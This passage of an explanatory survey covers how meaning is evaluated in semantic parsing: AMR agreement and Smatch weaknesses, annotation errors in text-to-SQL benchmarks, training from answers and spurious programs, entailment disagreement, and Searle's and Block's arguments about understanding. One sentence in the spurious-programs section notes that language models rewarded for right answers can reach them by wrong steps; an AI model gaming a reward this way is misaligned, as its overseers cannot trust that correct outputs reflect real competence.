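"Leave" is close in meaning to "go", and "refuses" is close to the opposite of "wants", but each counts as one mismatched triple. AMR marks negation with a single triple, so an annotator who misses the "not" gets the highest score in the table.

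With that caveat, the scores for human annotators are fairly consistent, at about 0.7 for beginners and 0.8 to 0.9 for people with more practice. *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) cites figures from AMR's creators, whose annotators scored 0.83 on news and 0.79 on web text against a consensus version, while newly trained annotators scored 0.71 against one another. Feng and colleagues gave six linguistics undergraduates a week of training, and they averaged 0.72, compared with 0.86 for experienced annotators. Wein and colleagues had three trained students annotate Spanish news, and each pair's agreement was between 0.83 and 0.89.

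Some of the beginners' trouble comes from the notation. PropBank's numbered roles have no fixed meaning, so the ARG2 of "tell" is the person who is told, but the ARG2 of "dislodge" is the place something is dislodged from. Feng and colleagues designed an alternative with named roles such as "theme" and "start". Beginners who used it reached 0.76, while the experienced annotators, who had designed it, did about as well with either system.

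Practice doesn't remove all disagreement between annotators, because some sentences have more than one reasonable reading. Wein and colleagues found that annotators differed over "the man's letter", which could be a letter that he owns or one that he wrote. In "They ignore the official's proposal", one annotator might treat the proposal as an act and another as the thing proposed. The researchers describe disagreements like these as differences of interpretation, consistent with both the guidelines and the sentence's meaning. For a perfect agreement score, annotators would have to choose the same reading whenever the English or Spanish allows more than one.

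### The cost of annotation

Beginners in Feng and colleagues' study took between 100 and 120 minutes, on average, to write AMR graphs for a batch of 50 sentences, or about two minutes per sentence. They were only slightly faster by their third batch. The sentences were short, averaging about eight words across the whole collection. Wein and colleagues spent over 200 hours on 586 graphs of news text, or about 20 minutes per graph, including some practice and corrections. The largest English AMR collection that Feng and colleagues used has 59,255 sentences. Annotating each sentence once would take about 2,000 hours at the faster rate and nearly 20,000 at the slower one.

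Writing database queries to match questions also takes a lot of time. Li (2023), in *Semantic Parsing in Limited Resource Conditions*, reports that SParC, a dataset of questions paired with SQL queries, required 1,000 hours of work by 15 computer science students. Li puts its size at about 10,000 pairs, which works out to six minutes per pair. *SParC* (2019) reports over 12,000 questions, which would bring the time down to about five minutes. The questions come in sequences, so an annotator often has to work out what a question means from the ones before it.

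Li gives two reasons for the expense. Suitable questions are hard to find, since only people interested in buying an insurance company's products ask about them, and few people can write the logical forms. Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019) also make this point in *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*. Researchers have therefore looked for things that ordinary people can provide instead, such as the answer to a question or a correction in plain English.

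In *Spider* (2018), Yu, Zhang and colleagues released 10,181 questions on 200 databases, which 11 students had paired with SQL queries. When they tested parsers on databases that had not appeared in training, the best one produced the right query only 12.4% of the time. Developers now need less training data, because they can give a general-purpose language model a description of the database and perhaps a few examples. In *GBV-SQL* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues built a system this way that returned the right result for 82.8% of Spider's test questions, though returning the right result is a somewhat more lenient measure than producing the right query. But a benchmark still needs an answer key, and people still write most of it.

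### High scores for wrong meanings

By 2022, semantic parsers built on language models were scoring between 0.82 and 0.84 on the standard AMR benchmark, about as high as AMR's creators had reported for people. To test whether the parsers were as good as human annotators, Opitz and Frank ran two of the best, one built on T5 and the other on BART, on the benchmark and on *The Little Prince*. From each source they selected 200 sentences for which the two parsers had produced different graphs, and human judges rated all 800 graphs. The judges counted a graph as acceptable if it was right or had only a very minor flaw.

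On the benchmark, 62% of each parser's graphs were acceptable. On *The Little Prince*, 69% of the T5 parser's graphs and 58% of the BART parser's were acceptable. The rest had errors that substantially distorted the meaning. In one example, a character asks the reader to imagine his amazement when an odd little voice woke him. The parser left out the waking, so the voice simply amazed him, yet the graph scored 0.88.

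The selection probably makes the parsers look worse than they were, because it excluded sentences on which both produced the same graph, and many of those must have been easy. The parsers' Smatch scores were also lower on the selected sentences, at 0.74 to 0.77, than on the full benchmark. Even so, the individual examples are hard to dismiss. Later parsers may well make fewer mistakes like leaving out the waking, but Smatch would still give that graph 0.88.

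Smatch also gave low scores to acceptable graphs. For one sentence, the human annotator chose "look over", meaning to examine something idly, while the parsers chose "look". Both of the parsers' graphs scored 0.2, but the judges accepted both.

Opitz and Frank found another problem in how researchers average the scores. The usual method pools the triples from all the sentences, so sentences with more triples count for more. "The bird sings" has three triples and "Jon Bon Jovi sings" has eight, because AMR records each part of the name. A parser can therefore raise its score more by copying names correctly than by working out who did what. On the benchmark sentences, the BART parser led the T5 parser by two points when the triples were pooled, but the lead disappeared when every sentence counted equally. The judges also had no clear preference between the two parsers on those sentences, and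 they preferred the T5 parser on *The Little Prince*.

These results undermine the comparison between parsers and people. Two human annotators who score 0.83 may differ mostly over matters like the man's letter. A parser can get the same score by making fewer but more serious mistakes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Errors in the answer keys

A computer can run queries, so they might seem easier to check than graphs. Text-to-SQL benchmarks pair each question with a database and a reference query, and scoring usually involves running the system's query and the reference query and comparing the results. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited the reference queries in BIRD and Spider 2.0, two of the most widely studied of these benchmarks.

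The researchers first had an AI agent, running on OpenAI's o3 model, investigate each example. The agent tested the reference query step by step by running its own queries on the database, then wrote a report. Two people independently checked every report that claimed an error, and a group of four settled disagreements. The researchers then searched the same databases for more errors of the kinds already found. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise.

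Auditors found errors in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 examples (62.8%) in the version of Spider 2.0 they examined. That version has 547 examples, but only those 121 have public reference queries. The Spider team updated its queries after the audit's cut-off date, so Spider's current error rate may be lower.

Jin and Zhu divided the errors into four kinds. Some examples had more than one kind, so the counts for the four kinds add up to more than the totals.

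| Kind of error | An example | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 flawed) | Spider 2.0 (76 flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't fit the question | Latitude and longitude in the wrong order | 77 | 37 |
| The annotator misunderstood the database | The question is about who posted something, but the query finds people who edited it | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator misunderstood the subject | "Grades 1 through 12" treated as K–12, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
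| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis", when two tables have a diagnosis column | 78 | 18 |

The most common kind of error has little to do with language. Annotators have to know what each column contains to write a correct query, and column names often don't make this clear. In the BIRD database on California schools, one column distinguishes schools from school districts. The benchmark's notes described that column as "unuseful", so several reference queries about schools ignored it. Ambiguous questions are a separate problem, because even a careful annotator can't write a single correct query for a question with two right answers.

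Both benchmark teams had taken precautions against errors. For BIRD, two people annotated each question separately and an expert reviewed the results. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and 5% in a second, so it must have seemed that few errors remained.

To find out whether the errors mattered, Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of the 100. They rewrote 41 reference queries and reworded 19 questions. In six cases they also changed the data, because a wrong query happened to give the right result. For example, one question asked for the slowest driver on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, and the reference query sorted the lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before two minutes. No recorded lap was long enough to expose the mistake, so they added a fictional driver who took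 11 minutes.

They then ran 16 publicly available systems on the sample before and after the corrections. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. CHESS went from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The systems that had been first and second dropped to seventh and eleventh. On average, a system moved five places.

Jin and Zhu summarised the change with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. The correlation between the rankings on the uncorrected and corrected samples was only 0.32. The sample has 100 questions, so a gap of three or four points between two systems is three or four questions, and the new order could easily change if somebody corrected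 the full set. The low correlation is still good evidence that the old order was unreliable.

After the corrections, about 16 of the average system's answers went from wrong to right and 8 went from right to wrong. So a flawed answer key also gives credit for mistakes, at least when a system makes the same mistake as the annotator. One system that fell, a model with extra training on text-to-SQL examples, had written two queries without an instruction to ignore duplicates that the annotators had also left out.

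That is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' result on the original Spider benchmark. Their system's score on the test set rose from 82.8% to 97.6% when they removed examples with flawed questions, queries or data. They had started looking for flaws because their system failed unexpectedly, and a search mainly among failures will find the bad examples that cost the system points but miss many of those that gave it undeserved points. Spider's questions are probably close to solved, but 97.6% may be somewhat too high.

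Auditors also disagree about how many errors there are. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, checked BIRD's development set by hand, with one person annotating, another reviewing and a final inspection. They corrected 412 examples, or 27%. Jin and Zhu corrected 48% of a random sample of 100 from the same set, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The AI agent may have found errors that people overlook, as it did in Mini-Dev, where it caught 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise's experts had reported and 90 that they hadn't. The two teams may also have differed on when a question is too vague to have a single right answer.

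## Using answers and judgments in place of meanings

Few people can write a database query for "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", but anyone with a map can work out that the answer is New Mexico. Since about 2010, researchers have therefore avoided much of the cost of annotation by asking ordinary people to answer questions, judge what follows from a sentence, or write questions and answers about it, rather than write logical forms. However, different meanings can lead to the same answer or judgment.

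### Learning from answers

Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010), in *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response*, trained a semantic parser using only feedback on whether its answers were right. The parser started with a short word list and some hand-set weights. For each of 250 questions about US geography, it ran its highest-scoring logical form on a database. If the answer was right, the training program kept that logical form as an example, as if an expert had written it. The program then retrained the parser on these examples and repeated the process until the examples stopped changing.

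The parser answered 22.2% of the training questions correctly before learning and 82.4% afterwards. On 250 new questions it scored 73.2%, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained on experts' logical forms. The researchers got the training answers by running logical forms experts had already written. The study therefore showed that a parser can learn from answers, but did not measure the cost of collecting them.

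This method learns nothing from a question unless the parser's first choice is right. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, used every candidate that gives the right answer, wherever the parser ranks it. Liang later set out the general method using four quantities:

- x is the utterance, such as "What is the largest prime less than 10?"
- c is the context, here the facts about which numbers are prime.
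- z is the logical form, which nobody records. Here it should be max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), the largest number that is both prime and below 10.
- y is the answer, 7.

A set of rules generates candidate logical forms for x. In Liang's small example, one rule translates "largest" as the maximum and another translates it as the minimum, because the parser doesn't yet know which is right. The parser gives each candidate a probability, p(z | x, c), which depends on adjustable weights, such as one for each rule. A computer can run any candidate in the context to get its denotation, ⟦z⟧c. The probability of the right answer is then the total probability of the candidates that produce it:

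p(y | x, c) = Σ p(z | x, c), summing over every z for which ⟦z⟧c = y

Training adjusts the weights to increase the sum of the logarithms of this probability across all the questions. In Liang's example of one step, four candidates have probabilities [0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3], and only the middle two give the right answer, so the right answer has a probability of 0.5. The training program sets the other two to zero and divides the middle two by 0.5, which gives [0, 0.8, 0.2, 0]. It then changes the weights to move the parser's probabilities towards these targets. In the prime example, the minimum gives 2 instead of 7, so training lowers the weight on the rule that translates "largest" as the minimum. Over hundreds of questions, the parser can learn what many words mean without seeing a logical form that a person wrote.

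At first, the parser's candidates included one with the right answer for only about 30% of the training questions. As the weights improved, so did the search, and the figure rose to about 97%. On Clarke and colleagues' test questions, the parser scored 84.0%, higher than their parser had scored even when trained on experts' logical forms. This shows that a parser trained on answers could compete with one trained on logical forms, but not that answers are better training data, because the two parsers differed in other ways.

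### Right answers from wrong programs

The targets [0, 0.8, 0.2, 0] give credit to both candidates that produce the right answer, with most of it going to the one the parser already ranked higher. If that candidate gives the right answer without representing what the question means, this step makes the parser worse. Researchers call such a logical form a spurious program.

For "the largest prime less than 10", a program could subtract 3 from 10, return the fourth prime, or find the largest prime that is no greater than 10. All of them give 7. Changing the number in the question separates them:

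| Program | Number is 10 | Number is 20 | Number is 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest prime less than the number (correct) | 7 | 19 | 17 |
| The number minus 3 | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| The fourth prime | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Largest prime no greater than the number | 7 | 19 | 19 |

Asking about 20 exposes two of the wrong programs. The last wrong program differs from the correct one only when the number is prime, so a researcher could try 20, 30 and 40 without noticing the error.

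Liang and colleagues' parser similarly learned that "sparse" refers to elevation, because Alaska is the most sparsely populated state and also has the highest elevation.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, measured how common spurious programs are. One of their examples is the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", about an athlete's results in three 400m races and two later relays:

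| Year | Position | Venue | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2nd | Hungary | 47.12 |
| 2003 | 1st | Finland | 46.69 |
| 2005 | 11th | Germany | 46.62 |
| 2007 | 1st | Thailand | 182.05 |
| 2008 | 7th | China | 180.32 |

The answer is Thailand, but a program can also get it by finding the row with the longest time, or by subtracting one from the last year in the table and looking up where the athlete competed in 2007. Across 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables, Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 25,000 logical forms per question that gave the right answer. Some of these, about 3,000 per question in the sample they checked, were different ways of writing the correct meaning, but most were spurious.

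To separate the candidate programs, Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered tables for each question by redrawing the cells in each column, then ran every candidate on all of them. They picked the five tables that best distinguished the candidates and asked crowd workers to answer the question for each table. (Jin and Zhu's fictional racing driver served the same purpose.) In 11.3% of cases, the workers' answers ruled out every candidate, and in 9% they ruled out the correct ones. In the rest, they eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs. Some workers made mistakes, and some altered tables made no sense, such as one in which a person died before being born. Even with perfect answers, the five tables would have reduced the candidates to a single meaning for only about a third of the questions.

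Spurious programs are most common when the right answer is easy to reach by luck. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) notes that if the answer is 2, a program can reach it by counting rows that happen to share some random property. A program that answers true or false has an even chance of being right. One dataset pairs each true-or-false sentence with four pictures, and *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) counted a program as right only if it was right about all four. This cut the chance of being right by luck from 1 in 2 to 1 in 16.

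Liang and colleagues went further with a set of questions about job adverts. Nearly half of the questions had no matching jobs in the original database, so any query that found nothing would look correct on them. They replaced the database with 100 invented jobs and gave each job each possible property, such as "company: IBM" or "language: Java", with a probability of 0.8. Two queries about unrelated properties will both return or both omit any given job with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the chance that they return exactly the same jobs is 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. This made the database unrealistic, since one job could have several employers.

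The order in which a parser finds programs matters too. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) used instructions for moving figures around a scene. One instruction was for the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moved the person in the red shirt to position 1 produced the right scene, but a parser that learned from it would take "man in the yellow hat" to mean somebody in a red shirt. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the right scene, and almost all were spurious.

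An untrained parser builds programs one piece at a time, so short programs start with much higher probabilities than long ones. In an example from Guu and colleagues, a short spurious program, which reaches the right result by the wrong steps, starts out 100 times as likely as the correct one, so it gets about 99% of the credit. They added randomness to the search and shared the credit more evenly among all the programs that gave the right result. Their parser beat the previous best by more than 30 points on the hardest of three sets of instructions.

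Later methods compared programs with one another. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021), Gupta, Singh and Gardner favoured programs that translated the same phrase in the same way in related sentences. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023), Lee, Kim and Jung ran the candidates on various inputs and discarded those whose results were very different from the majority's. A majority vote can work even when most candidates are wrong, because wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. Pasupat and Liang found that when their altered tables left more than one group of candidates, one group was usually much larger than the others.

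Developers who train language models by rewarding right answers face the same problem, because a model can reach a right answer by wrong steps.

Another way to avoid spurious programs is to let workers choose the meaning in a form they can read. In *Don't paraphrase, detect!*, Herzig and Berant (2019) used rules to generate logical forms, each with a clumsy English version, such as "river that traverses California and that has the largest length". Workers saw a real question, like "What is the longest river in California?", and picked the clumsy version that matched it. Earlier researchers had asked workers to rewrite the clumsy sentences in natural English, but the workers tended to copy their style, and the rules generated questions that people rarely ask. In the geography data, 55% of the generated examples involved negation, compared with 1% of real questions. A parser trained on the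 workers' choices averaged 70.6% accuracy on two datasets, compared with 51.3% for the rewriting method and 84.9% for a parser trained on experts' logical forms.

### Judging what follows from a sentence

Answers are useful when there is a database or a scene to ask about. For other sentences, researchers often show people two sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first. Few everyday inferences meet the logicians' standard, which requires the second sentence to be true whenever the first is. Most people who read "Ana cancelled her 4.30 meeting" would conclude that she won't be in a meeting at 4.30, though she could have agreed to a different one.

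Ido Dagan and colleagues therefore proposed a looser relation, textual entailment, for testing language systems. By their definition, one text entails another if people who read the first would typically conclude that the second is "most likely true", given an ordinary grasp of the language and common background knowledge. Many benchmarks ask people to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) gives the example "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water." This sentence entails that the woman is outside, contradicts the claim that she is in her living room, and is neutral about whether she has brown hair.

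The definition depends on what a typical reader would infer, but it doesn't specify who that reader is or how much they know. Dagan and colleagues wrote that the definition was not yet mature. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an early dispute in which Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about which inferences count and how much knowledge of the world a reader may use. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, and that systems should model the inferences people actually make. Most dataset builders have sided with Manning. They give many people short instructions and use the most common label, or the average rating, as the right answer. This makes entailment data cheap to collect, but it assumes that each pair has one right answer and that people who choose a different one are mistaken.

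### When readers disagree

To test this assumption, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to move a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

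If people disagree only because of random errors, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fit two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings. The two models did equally well on most pairs. When they differed, the model with several curves nearly always did better, so a new group of raters tended to split in the same way as the first. The average rating for such a pair may be one that hardly anybody would give.

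Nie and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), also found widespread disagreement when people chose from fixed labels, so the slider probably didn't cause it. Random carelessness alone can't explain these results, but they don't show that both sides are reasonable. If many people misread the instructions in the same way, their ratings would also form a second peak.

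*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) identifies ten sources of disagreement and groups them under unclear meanings, vague guidelines and the behaviour of annotators. For example, the meaning of "Some students came" is unclear because many people would say it entails that not all of them came, but a speaker can add "In fact, all came" without contradiction. Annotators would agree more often if clearer guidelines told them which kind of inference to count, but their answers would then follow the guidelines and may not match what they would infer as ordinary readers.

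Discussion might settle some disagreements between annotators. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) studied sentences like "She started the book", in which the listener has to supply an activity such as reading or writing. The researchers found that annotators disagreed because each had imagined one scenario and had trouble thinking of another. They expected annotators who could compare scenarios to reach a consensus. If so, these disagreements are neither random noise nor permanent differences of opinion.

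*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) criticizes most research on entailment for still assuming a single true label. It proposes treating variation in people's labels as a normal part of understanding language and studying its causes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some new evidence, although it covers the labelling of texts in general, not entailment. It compared 13 language models with a human annotator whose labels the researchers had set aside. In the studies where people agreed with one another fairly well, the models' average agreement with that annotator was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones, where 1 is perfect. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that people had disagreed about.

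If careless annotators had caused the human disagreement, the models should have agreed with one another on those texts. The result therefore suggests that the texts or the labelling instructions were unclear. A second group of people would provide stronger evidence, since the models learned from human writing and may share human confusions.

If 60% of readers say that one sentence follows from another and 40% say that it doesn't, a system scored against the most common label gets no credit for siding with the 40%, the same as if it had given an answer no reader would accept. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that systems should predict the whole spread of human judgments. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why measuring the amount of disagreement is not enough to evaluate such predictions. If 80% of people would apply a label and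 a system predicts 20%, the system has the amount of disagreement right, since both splits are equally divided, but it has the majority on the wrong side. Researchers therefore also have to measure how far the predicted percentage is from the real one. The same paper notes that developers optimise language models to predict majority labels.

### Writing questions about a sentence

An entailment label records one fact about a pair of sentences. Michael, Stanovsky and colleagues (2017) wanted ordinary people to record most of the information in a single sentence about who did what to whom. In *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations*, they represent this information as a list of questions and answers. For a news sentence that begins "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the list includes "What will he join?" (the board) and "How old is Pierre Vinken?" (61 years old).

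Each worker saw a sentence with up to four words underlined and wrote as many questions as possible using those words, with answers taken from the sentence. Two more workers then answered each question or rejected it. Workers got 20 cents for writing at least one question and answer per underlined word, plus a bonus for each extra question that passed this check. The bonus was 6 cents for the first extra question, 9 cents for the second, and kept rising. The project collected 107,880 usable questions for about 5,000 sentences.

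For the main training set, one worker wrote questions for each group of words, at 8 cents per word or punctuation mark, or about $2 a sentence. For another 253 sentences, five workers wrote questions for each group, at 44 cents a word, or about $11 a sentence. A single worker's questions captured just over 60% of the relations that experts had marked in existing datasets, while the five workers' questions together captured more than 90%, leaving aside connecting words such as "but" and "instead". The workers tended to miss small phrases such as "so far".

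The questions also recorded information that the sentences only implied. For example, one worker asked "Who conducted the poll?" about a mention of a "Gallup poll". But graphs generated automatically from the questions scored only 0.58 when matched against experts' AMR graphs, even with the labels on the links ignored. Many of the missing links represented things like quantities and parts of a whole, which AMR marks with special labels.

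The rules for writing questions limit what the workers can record. For "Every doctor visited a school", a worker could write "Who visited a school?", with the answer "Every doctor". The worker couldn't ask whether the doctors all went to the same school, because the rules exclude yes-or-no questions and the sentence doesn't contain the answer. A computer also can't run a list of English questions as it can run a database query. In Michael and colleagues' graphs, the links are labeled with the workers' questions, so a program still has to interpret English to use them.

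## Whether the right action or answer is enough

Researchers who train a parser on answers treat each answer as evidence of a meaning that nobody wrote down. Some people go further and hold that understanding is just responding in the right way. Liang starts from a modest version of this idea to narrow down the notion of understanding, requiring only that a system produce an appropriate action in response to an utterance. By this standard, an assistant that removes the right meetings from a calendar has understood the request, whatever happened inside it.

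SHRDLU and LUNAR fit this definition well because users could see whether the response was right. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm in a world of blocks and boxes. In one command that Liang cites, the user told it to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and "put it into the box". To obey, it had to work out that "the one" meant a block, check which block the arm held, compare its height with the others, and decide that "it" meant the taller block rather than the one it already held. LUNAR, built by William Woods and his colleagues, acted by giving answers about moon rocks, which it looked up in a database.

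Programmers wrote the rules for both systems by hand, and Liang reports that such systems became increasingly difficult to extend beyond their narrow subjects. Someone who watched SHRDLU move blocks might well have thought it understood English, even though it could not have handled a request to cancel a meeting.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test that judges a machine only by its answers comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Turing's sample questions covered poetry, arithmetic and chess. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator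 would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Turing's criterion differs from Liang's because an appropriate response can still reveal that the respondent is a machine, as when it instantly gives an interrogator the product of two ten-digit numbers. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque distinguishes convincing someone that she is talking to a Chinese person with a whole life behind them from convincing her that her Chinese has been understood. He thinks this difference shows most clearly what is wrong with Turing's test.

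### Judging people by what they do

The main appeal of judging understanding by responses is that anyone can do it. Two people who disagree about what meaning is can still look at a calendar and agree that the budget review is gone. People also judge one another this way, deciding whether a colleague understood a request by what she says or does. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, observes that people generally take language at face value and assume that whatever produced it can think.

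Rapaport also responds to people who dismiss language models because they only predict the next word. He points out that one could just as well describe the brain as a system for firing neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that those firings yield meaning. He thinks it is far from clear that language models understand, but if the comparison is fair, a description of their lowest-level mechanism can't settle the question.

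In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) is not persuaded by the comparison with other people. For him, the issue is what he attributes to others when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. A person can treat responses as evidence of understanding, as Bieger and Thórisson do, and still deny that understanding consists in giving those responses. That position is weaker than Liang's starting position, though a tester who held it might run exactly the same tests.

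Searle also denies that people judge by behaviour alone. They attribute mental states to dogs and apes partly because the animals' behaviour makes no sense otherwise, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to humans, with eyes, noses and skin. He concedes that anyone would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but thinks they would stop doing so on learning that a man inside was shuffling symbols according to rules.

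People do revise their judgments like this. A teacher who learns that a pupil memorised a proof will think less of the pupil's grasp of it. But the teacher would probably ask for a slightly different proof, and if the pupil could produce that and others like it, the discovery would stop mattering. At least in this case, what happens inside the pupil seems to matter because it helps predict what the pupil will do next.

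### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but when asked, the program could print "no" because its programmers had given it a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

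Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. By matching shapes according to the rules, he passes characters back out of the room. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

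1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow the program's rules by hand and give the same answers as a native speaker.
2. That person would not understand Chinese.
3. A computer has nothing, merely by running the program, that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He says that machines can think, since brains are machines, and accepts that people might one day build an artificial machine that thinks. He meant his conclusion to apply to SHRDLU as much as to Schank's program.

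Searle assumes that the rules exist and that a person could follow them. LLaMA-3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion internal numbers, and producing one word fragment takes roughly one multiplication for each. A person who did one multiplication a second would need almost 13,000 years per fragment. This scale gives some reason to distrust a conclusion based on picturing one man with a rule book and a pile of paper, though Searle could reasonably reply that speed has nothing to do with understanding.

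The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, which he calls the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

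The computer scientist John McCarthy wasn't persuaded. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He agrees with Searle that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but argues that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. He has a point about the logic, because what is false of a whole can be true of something in it. For example, a cell in a person's body can divide without the person dividing.

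If somebody asks the man in Chinese whether he understands Chinese, the rules will presumably lead him to write that he does. Asked in English, he will say no. Searle relies on the English answer because the part of the man that handles English knows the stories are about restaurants, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. His opponents would dispute that claim about the Chinese part. Searle in turn accuses them of begging the question, since their only ground for crediting the system with understanding is that its answers are right. Both complaints seem fair, and the thought experiment doesn't settle which side is correct.

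Searle also worries that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. Even his stomach might qualify, since it processes information at some level of description. He anticipates the objection that stomachs process food, and answers that to the man in the room the characters carry no more information than food does. Here he again treats the man's point of view as the one that matters. Liang's criterion avoids this worry because a stomach can't respond to an utterance with an appropriate action.

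**Whether a body would help.** Another group suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle notes that they are conceding that understanding is not just a matter of handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this, so he understands no more than before.

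Searle wrote that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics". Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models have made this claim out of date. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, so "shoe" ends up nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Many models can also identify an apple in a photograph. Rapaport would count the lists as syntax, because he reserves "semantics" for relations between a system and the world outside it. Identifying photographs is a better candidate for semantics on his definition, but Searle could say that photographs also reach the model as numbers, which the man in his Chinese room could process without knowing that they came from a camera. The disagreement is about grounding, the connection between words and things outside language.

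Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the nerve cells with water pipes and has the man open and close the valves according to the rules. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding. He does not explain what that power is, and calls it an empirical question whether things other than brains could have it. This makes his position hard to use, because if two systems responded identically in every situation and only one had the power, no test of their responses could show which one.

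The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that in 2010 Searle restated his conclusion as the claim that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. His 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing. If consciousness is the main issue, Searle's objection to Liang becomes the same as the experience view's, and many people could accept it and still want to know which systems follow instructions reliably.

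### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works much more simply than a brain or Schank's program. Only a finite number of typed conversations fit into a one-hour test, so programmers could in principle list every one in which one party sounds like a sensible person. When the interrogator types something, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. If the interrogator writes "Hello, how was your weekend?", the machine might reply "Wet. We stayed in and played cards," and the list will contain a continuation for whatever the interrogator types next.

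In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that would sound intelligent for an hour just by searching a list. He used cases like this to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He held that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

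*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this and maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour gives it away, not its inner process. Levesque mentions a related objection from Virginia Savova and Leonid Peshkin that programmers can't fix the list of replies in advance, because the right reply often depends on what is going on around the speakers. For example, a list written last year has no sensible answer to a question about this morning's news.

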